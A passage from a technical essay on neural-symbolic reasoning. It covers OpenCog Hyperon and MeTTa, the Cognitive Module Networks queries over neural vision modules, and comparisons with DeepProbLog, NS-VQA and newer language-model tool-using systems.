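The exclamation mark makes the interpreter evaluate the expression at once. `&self` is the AtomSpace that holds the program, and the comma has the same function as the "and" in the BindLink. The result is `(Inheritance sparrow animal)`. The word `match` is a *grounded atom*, an atom that wraps data or code from outside MeTTa. Numbers are also grounded atoms, and a developer can wrap a Python function or a PyTorch model as one. When an expression begins with a grounded atom that wraps code, the interpreter runs the code.

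The old OpenCog relied on outside functions for every truth-value formula. In MeTTa, a developer can write the formula itself as an entry in the AtomSpace:

```
(= (modus-ponens $a $ba $bna)
   (+ (* $ba $a) (* $bna (- 1 $a))))
```

Here `$a` stands for P(A), `$ba` for P(B|A) and `$bna` for P(B|¬A). Only the arithmetic operations remain outside MeTTa. Another MeTTa program can look up, inspect or replace this formula, which the URE couldn't do with a formula written in Python. Writing the formula in MeTTa doesn't by itself produce gradients, though.

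A neural network wrapped as a grounded atom still cannot be inspected. Adam Vandervorst, a contributor to the overview, points out that a query can return the number of inputs a MeTTa function takes, but for a grounded function the developer must supply that number separately. Changes to outside code can also break programs. When developers gave the comma its special meaning in `match`, they broke a program that had used it to mean a pair.

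Hyperon can also connect to neural networks through *spaces*. A space is a common interface for anything that can answer pattern queries, so the reasoner can query a network in much the same way as it queries the ordinary AtomSpace, which is itself a space. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) describes a "Neural Space" for large language models that automatically translates between MeTTa and ordinary language. For example, it might turn a query with a blank for the colour of a canary into an English question, then fill in the blank with the model's answer, "yellow".

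But translating a network's output into words breaks the chain of calculations that tensor truth values were designed to preserve. The word "yellow" doesn't include the calculation that produced it, so an error in a later conclusion can't propagate back through it to the network's weights. A neural space of this kind makes a network easier to query, but it doesn't make the reasoning trainable, as differentiable PLN was meant to do.

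A more closely integrated design would keep the network's tensors inside the AtomSpace. Knowt's *Hyperon AGI and ASI Whitepaper Study Notes*, a second-hand summary, list this as an alternative to wrapping existing models and associate it with predictive coding. In predictive coding, each part of a network predicts activity in a neighbouring part and uses its errors to correct itself. Goertzel's *ActPC-Geom* (2025) proposes a version of predictive coding for joining neural and symbolic learning.

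### Hyperon in 2026

MeTTa took several years to reach the public. *Reflective Metagraph Rewriting as a Foundation for an AGI "Language of Thought"* (2021) still described its syntax as undecided. SingularityNET and its partners in the ASI Alliance announced Hyperon Alpha 1, the first public release, on 13 November 2025. The ASI Alliance said the release was already fast on sparse tasks with a lot of pattern matching, and that later modules would extend this speed to denser workloads. Neural networks use dense matrix arithmetic, so the release did not yet solve the speed problem Goertzel had described.

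By March 2026, the Hyperon project's forum listed a reference interpreter for experiments with neural-symbolic integration and a library for calling large language models from MeTTa scripts. It also listed PLN, which it described as a system for deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning under uncertainty, without mentioning training by gradient descent.

The most visible result so far is OmegaClaw, an agent written in MeTTa that combines large language models with memory and reasoning in the AtomSpace. In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab* (2026), Goertzel reported that it made only "rather light use" of symbolic reasoning. It also lacked trained layers to connect a language model's internal activity to structures in the AtomSpace. The agents nevertheless seemed more mind-like to Goertzel than an ordinary chatbot, though he based this impression on conversations rather than a controlled comparison.

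After the AGI-26 conference in summer 2026, Goertzel's *Seeding RSI Toward ASI* described OmegaClaw as "not yet an AGI" and proposed adding one component at a time. Each component, neural or symbolic, would sit behind a standard interface called a Module Space, and the team would compare the system with and without that component. The team didn't yet have the tests this would require.

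## Cognitive Module Networks: a logical query that runs neural networks

OpenCog's differentiable logic could trace an error back through several steps of inference, but only as far as the truth values that someone had entered in the AtomSpace. In *Cognitive Module Networks for Grounded Reasoning*, Potapov, Belikov and colleagues (2019) replaced those stored values with neural networks. A query now runs the networks while OpenCog works out the answer, and an error in the answer can be traced back to the networks' weights.

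### Why labels are not enough

The 2018 retrieval tool ran its detector and then reasoned over the labels. A year later, the group argued that this was inadequate even for retrieval. One user might search for a happy child and another for a jumping boy, and the same boy could fit both descriptions. If the detector gives each box only its most probable label, the AtomSpace might contain "boy" but not "child", "happy" or "jumping".

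Storing more labels would help with these searches, but not with a question such as "are the chairs similar?". Two boxes can both be labelled "chair" however different the chairs look, so a system has to go back to the image features to compare them.

Potapov and colleagues proposed a separate yes-or-no classifier for each concept, which OpenCog would run only when a question required it. An ordinary classifier divides a total probability of 1 among its labels, so a higher score for "boy" means a lower one for "child", although every boy is a child. The group doubted that any two concepts exclude each other completely, since even a boat can be shaped like a banana. OpenCog would answer "Is the boy happy?" by running the classifiers for "boy" and "happy". To answer "What color is the car?", it would look up which concepts are colours and run the classifiers for those.

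A program could run every classifier on every box in advance, and the group conceded that this might not take much computation. Relations such as "looking in the same direction as" take more, because a network would need to process the features of every pair of boxes, whereas the retrieval tool only had to compare two stored numbers.

### Is the zebra fat?

The paper's first query that runs neural networks looks like this in simplified notation:

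```
FIND   $X is a bounding box
       runNN($X, zebra)
       runNN($X, fat)
```

The Pattern Matcher tries each box in the AtomSpace as $X. The other two clauses are grounded predicates, so for each one OpenCog calls a Python function, `runNN`, which passes the visual features stored with the box to the network for "zebra" or "fat". The function converts the network's output to a truth value, and the query combines the two truth values with "and".

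If the picture contains a thin zebra and a fat hippo, the zebra's box might score 0.95 for "zebra" and 0.10 for "fat", and the hippo's box 0.03 and 0.90. If "and" takes the smaller number, the boxes score 0.10 and 0.03, so neither matches "fat zebra". The hippo's fatness doesn't count towards the zebra because a match needs high scores from both networks for the same box.

This version can't train the networks, because `runNN` returns an ordinary truth value, which breaks the chain of calculations that backpropagation needs. The group's CogNets library fixes this with CogModule, a class that extends PyTorch's standard class for neural network components. A CogModule works as a normal PyTorch module but also attaches itself to an atom, so the atom for "zebra" can carry the network that recognises zebras. When a query reaches that atom, the general function `callMethod` fetches the network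 and runs it. Another method, `call_forward_tv`, reduces the network's output to a tensor truth value, which PyTorch can trace.

The fruit example shows how training would work. Suppose a network gives the fruit in a photograph a 0.6 probability of being an apple, 75% of apples are green, and 20% of other fruits are green. Modus ponens gives a probability of 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.53, that the fruit is green. If it is green, gradient descent adjusts the network's weights to raise the 0.6, even if nobody has labeled the photograph "apple".

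However, the network may not learn to recognise apples. The loss is lowest when the network outputs 1 for every green fruit and 0 for every other fruit. PLN then predicts "green" with probability 0.75 for the green fruits and 0.2 for the rest, which is as close as this formula can get to the correct answers. A network that receives colour information could therefore learn to detect green things, and the AtomSpace would still list it under "apple". Potapov and colleagues wanted to train networks to give outputs "that lead to correct conclusions", but in this case training would improve the conclusions by making the network worse at recognising apples.

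Labelling some apples would reduce this risk, as would asking about properties other than colour. Berlot-Attwell reports that Subramanian and colleagues studied a different module network and found that its modules often did not do what their names suggested. Supervising each module's output reduced this problem but required additional labels.

### What color is the cylinder?

The group's main example takes its modules from TbD, the CLEVR model that answers a question by passing attention maps from one module to the next. To turn the question into the query OpenCog needs, the group suggested using either RelEx, OpenCog's language parser, or TbD's program generator, whose output translates easily into Atomese. They wrote that the program generator works well for CLEVR but can't handle COCO VQA, a set of questions about everyday photographs, whereas RelEx can be applied there despite its limitations.

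Potapov and colleagues admitted that replacing TbD's executor with OpenCog would achieve little by itself. The query would be a series of nested calls in the order TbD already uses, with nothing for the reasoner to work out. They therefore removed the module that reports a colour and turned the question into a search:

```
FIND   $X is a color
       filter(cylinder)
       filter($X)
```

The AtomSpace contains facts such as "red is a color". The Pattern Matcher tries each colour as $X and runs the corresponding filter module. CLEVR has eight colours, so this can take eight colour modules, while TbD needs only one. In return, a developer can add a colour by supplying a module and a fact, without retraining a final classifier that has a fixed list of answers.

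Whether the search finds the right colour depends on what the modules return. Consider a scene with a red cube on the left and a green cylinder on the right, and reduce each attention map to two cells:

| Module or combination | Left cell (red cube) | Right cell (green cylinder) | Highest value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cylinder | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| red | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.96 |
| green | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
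| cylinder and red, cell by cell | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| cylinder and green, cell by cell | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

If each module returns a single number for the whole image, such as its highest value, the picture scores 0.97 for "cylinder" and 0.96 for "red". Both clauses hold, so the query returns red as the cylinder's colour, along with green at a slightly lower score. In effect, it returns every colour in any picture that contains a cylinder, and a CLEVR scene can have ten objects. If the modules instead return maps and "and" takes the minimum in each cell, red's score drops to 0.03 and the query returns only green.

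The paper supports both readings. In the text, the reasoner searches for a value of $X that produces "a non-empty final attention map", which implies that the maps are combined before they are reduced to a number. The printed code instead runs the cylinder and colour modules separately on the whole image, and `call_forward_tv` reduces each output to a truth value before the "and" combines them. Because the colour module never receives the cylinder's map, the query as printed would wrongly accept red.

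The mistake is easy to fix. The colour module could take the cylinder's map as an input, as the filter modules of Mascharka and colleagues do. Alternatively, the query could include a variable for the object, as in the zebra query, so that "cylinder" and "red" must be true of the same object.

### A rule that changes which module runs

With declarative queries, OpenCog can also rewrite a question before answering it. Potapov and colleagues gave the example "To the left of what object is the green pyramid?" They suggested that people would probably find the pyramid first and then look to its right. A program that follows the wording would run the "left" module on each of the other objects in turn and check whether the resulting map includes the pyramid. This could take nine runs if there are nine other objects.

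Suppose the AtomSpace holds the rule

left(X, Y) :– right(Y, X)

which means that X is to the left of Y if Y is to the right of X. The URE can use it to turn the search for an object with the pyramid on its left into a search for an object to the right of the pyramid. One run of the "right" module, starting from the pyramid, then covers all the candidates. TbD's fixed executor can't make this change.

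The rule is always true of positions in a picture, but the outputs of trained modules may not satisfy it. If the "right" module misses objects near the edge of the image and the "left" module doesn't, the rewritten query will give a different answer from the original. The example is also hypothetical for TbD, since CLEVR contains no pyramids.

### Two digits that add up to seven

For their last example, Potapov and colleagues borrowed a problem from DeepProbLog, a logic programming language that includes neural networks. They had criticised it because its published applications were mostly toy problems such as this one. The system receives pictures of two handwritten digits and the information that they add up to 7, and has to identify the digits. The OpenCog query is

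```
FIND   $X + $Y = 7
       the module for $X accepts image 1
       the module for $Y accepts image 2
```

Eight pairs of digits, from 0 and 7 to 7 and 0, satisfy the first line. Each number's atom has a module that recognises that digit. Truth values for whole images work here because each image contains only one digit.

Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019) wrote the same knowledge in DeepProbLog as a rule: the sum of two images is N if a network reads the first as one number, the same network reads the second as another, and the numbers add up to N. DeepProbLog computes the probability of the sum by adding up the probabilities of all the pairs that could produce it:

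P(sum = 7) = P₁(0)·P₂(7) + P₁(1)·P₂(6) + … + P₁(7)·P₂(0)

Here P₁(0) is the probability that the first image shows a 0. Suppose the network assigns the first image a probability of 0.7 for 3 and 0.3 for 5, and the second image 0.6 for 4 and 0.4 for 2. The pair 3 and 4 has probability 0.42, and the pair 5 and 2 has probability 0.12, so the sum is 7 with probability 0.54.

This is enough to train the network without labelling individual digits. Given that the sum is 7, the pair 3 and 4 accounts for 0.42 of the 0.54, or 78%. Gradient descent therefore pushes the probability that the first image is a 3 from 0.70 towards 0.78. Manhaeve and colleagues trained their classifier only on pairs of images and their sums. Their model also works on multi-digit numbers without further training.

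Potapov and colleagues printed the OpenCog query but no formula for combining the eight pairs. The most probable pair would identify the digits, but its probability, 0.42, isn't the probability of the sum. The group also recommended separate yes-or-no modules for concepts like "boy" and "child". If such modules were used for digits and always output 1, every pair would fit perfectly, whatever the sum, so training on correct sums alone would never correct them. DeepProbLog avoids this problem because its network's ten probabilities must add up to 1, so a higher probability for 3 lowers the others. OpenCog would need the same constraint or examples of wrong sums.

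Adding up every possibility takes more computation as the numbers get longer. Valentin, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *On Scaling Neurosymbolic Programming through Guided Logical Inference*, note that a naive program has to check 10,000 combinations of digits for a pair of two-digit numbers and 100 million for a pair of four-digit numbers. In their tests, DeepProbLog took 0.024 seconds of reasoning per example for one-digit numbers and 0.48 seconds for two-digit numbers. With three-digit numbers, it did not finish training within six hours.

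Their own method, DPNL, fills in one digit at a time and stops as soon as the remaining digits can't change the outcome. If it tries 3 and 5 as the last digits of the two numbers but the sum ends in 7, it skips every combination with those last digits. DPNL gives exact probabilities. On four-digit numbers, it took 1.25 seconds per example and got 82.6% of sums correct. An approximate version with a time limit of 0.05 seconds got 83.5% correct, so the exact calculation brought no benefit there. An OpenCog query that added up all its matches would face the same growth, and the Pattern Matcher would need a similar way to rule out combinations early.

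### Separating vision from reasoning

Potapov and colleagues say they re-implemented TbD with OpenCog's reasoner and reproduced the DeepProbLog example, but they report no accuracy, speed or training results for either. They also say their approach applies naturally to COCO VQA, again without results. The paper presents a design with worked queries, but does not show whether the OpenCog version of TbD matched the original's 99.1% accuracy on CLEVR.

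The system they criticised most directly was *Neural-Symbolic VQA* (Yi, Wu and colleagues, 2018), which separated vision from reasoning completely. One network turns the picture into a table that lists each object's shape, size, colour, material and position. A second network turns the question into a program, and ordinary Python code runs the program on the table. The system scored 99.8% on CLEVR. It needed only 270 example programs, compared with the 700,000 used for TbD, though it also needed 4,000 annotated images and a larger set of questions and answers.

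Potapov and colleagues acknowledged that the separation worked for CLEVR but called it an "oversimplification" that would not scale to real-world reasoning. The high score is consistent with their criticism because CLEVR's questions concern only the properties in the table. A question like "are the chairs similar?" would need a column for every way chairs can differ.

Yi and colleagues reported weaker results in less familiar conditions. They trained the system on pictures in which cubes had four of the eight colours and cylinders had the other four, then tested it on pictures with the colours swapped. Accuracy fell to 63.9%, below TbD's 75.4%. On questions that people had written freely about CLEVR scenes, the system reached about 68%. Yi and colleagues wrote that building scene descriptions that generalise to truly new situations remained a challenge.

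But the colour test is poor evidence against separating the two halves, because the vision network had learned to judge shape partly by colour. When Yi and colleagues trained a shape classifier on greyscale images instead, accuracy on the swapped colours rose to 98.4%, with no change to the reasoning. They could find and fix the fault quickly because the table showed which half had failed.

The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner keeps more of the image without giving up this clarity. As Berlot-Attwell explains, it stores a list of features for each object instead of a fixed set of labels. To check whether an object is red, the system compares those features with a learned representation of "red". This is close to the on-demand classification that Potapov and colleagues wanted, although a fixed executor still runs the program. With 100 images of a new colour, the system reached 93.9% accuracy,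 6.1 percentage points higher than TbD.

CLEVR scores no longer distinguish between these designs. *NeSyCoCo* (2024), a later neuro-symbolic system, scored 99.7%, the same as a purely neural model it was compared with. It scored 95% on a harder set of visual puzzles built from CLEVR scenes, and human evaluators traced all five of its errors to wrong annotations.

### Language models that write the program

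Large language models now do the step for which Potapov's group used RelEx or TbD's program generator. Given a question and a list of vision tools, a language model can write a program that calls them. To answer "are the chairs similar?", the program might use a detector to find the chairs, cut them out of the picture, and pass both images to another model to compare. Nobody has to define the query in advance or build a parser for one data set.

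The program itself is still hard to train. A choice between two modules is all or nothing, so backpropagation can't adjust it gradually. Earlier module networks had the same difficulty. Berlot-Attwell describes one by Hu and colleagues that could learn to write programs by trial and error, but it scored 14 percentage points lower on CLEVR that way than when it first imitated an expert parser. CogModule has this problem too, since it passes errors to the networks that ran but gives no signal about whether OpenCog should have run different ones.

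By 2026, programs that call separate vision tools were no longer the newest approach. *Explain Before You Answer* (Ke, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 100 studies of step-by-step visual reasoning and now covers work up to June 2026. It divides the field's development into five stages and places language models that call vision tools in the second. In the third, the model that calls the tools can process images itself, and in the fourth, such models work through a picture in explicit steps. In the fifth, agentic models explore an image to find the regions that matter to their goal.

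Models of this last kind come closest to a reasoner that Potapov and colleagues only imagined in 2019, one that chooses its next vision module based on what the previous ones found. A trained network now makes that choice, so there is no rule such as left(X, Y) :– right(Y, X) for a person to read or correct. Ke and colleagues still list hallucinations and tool integration among the field's main unsolved problems.
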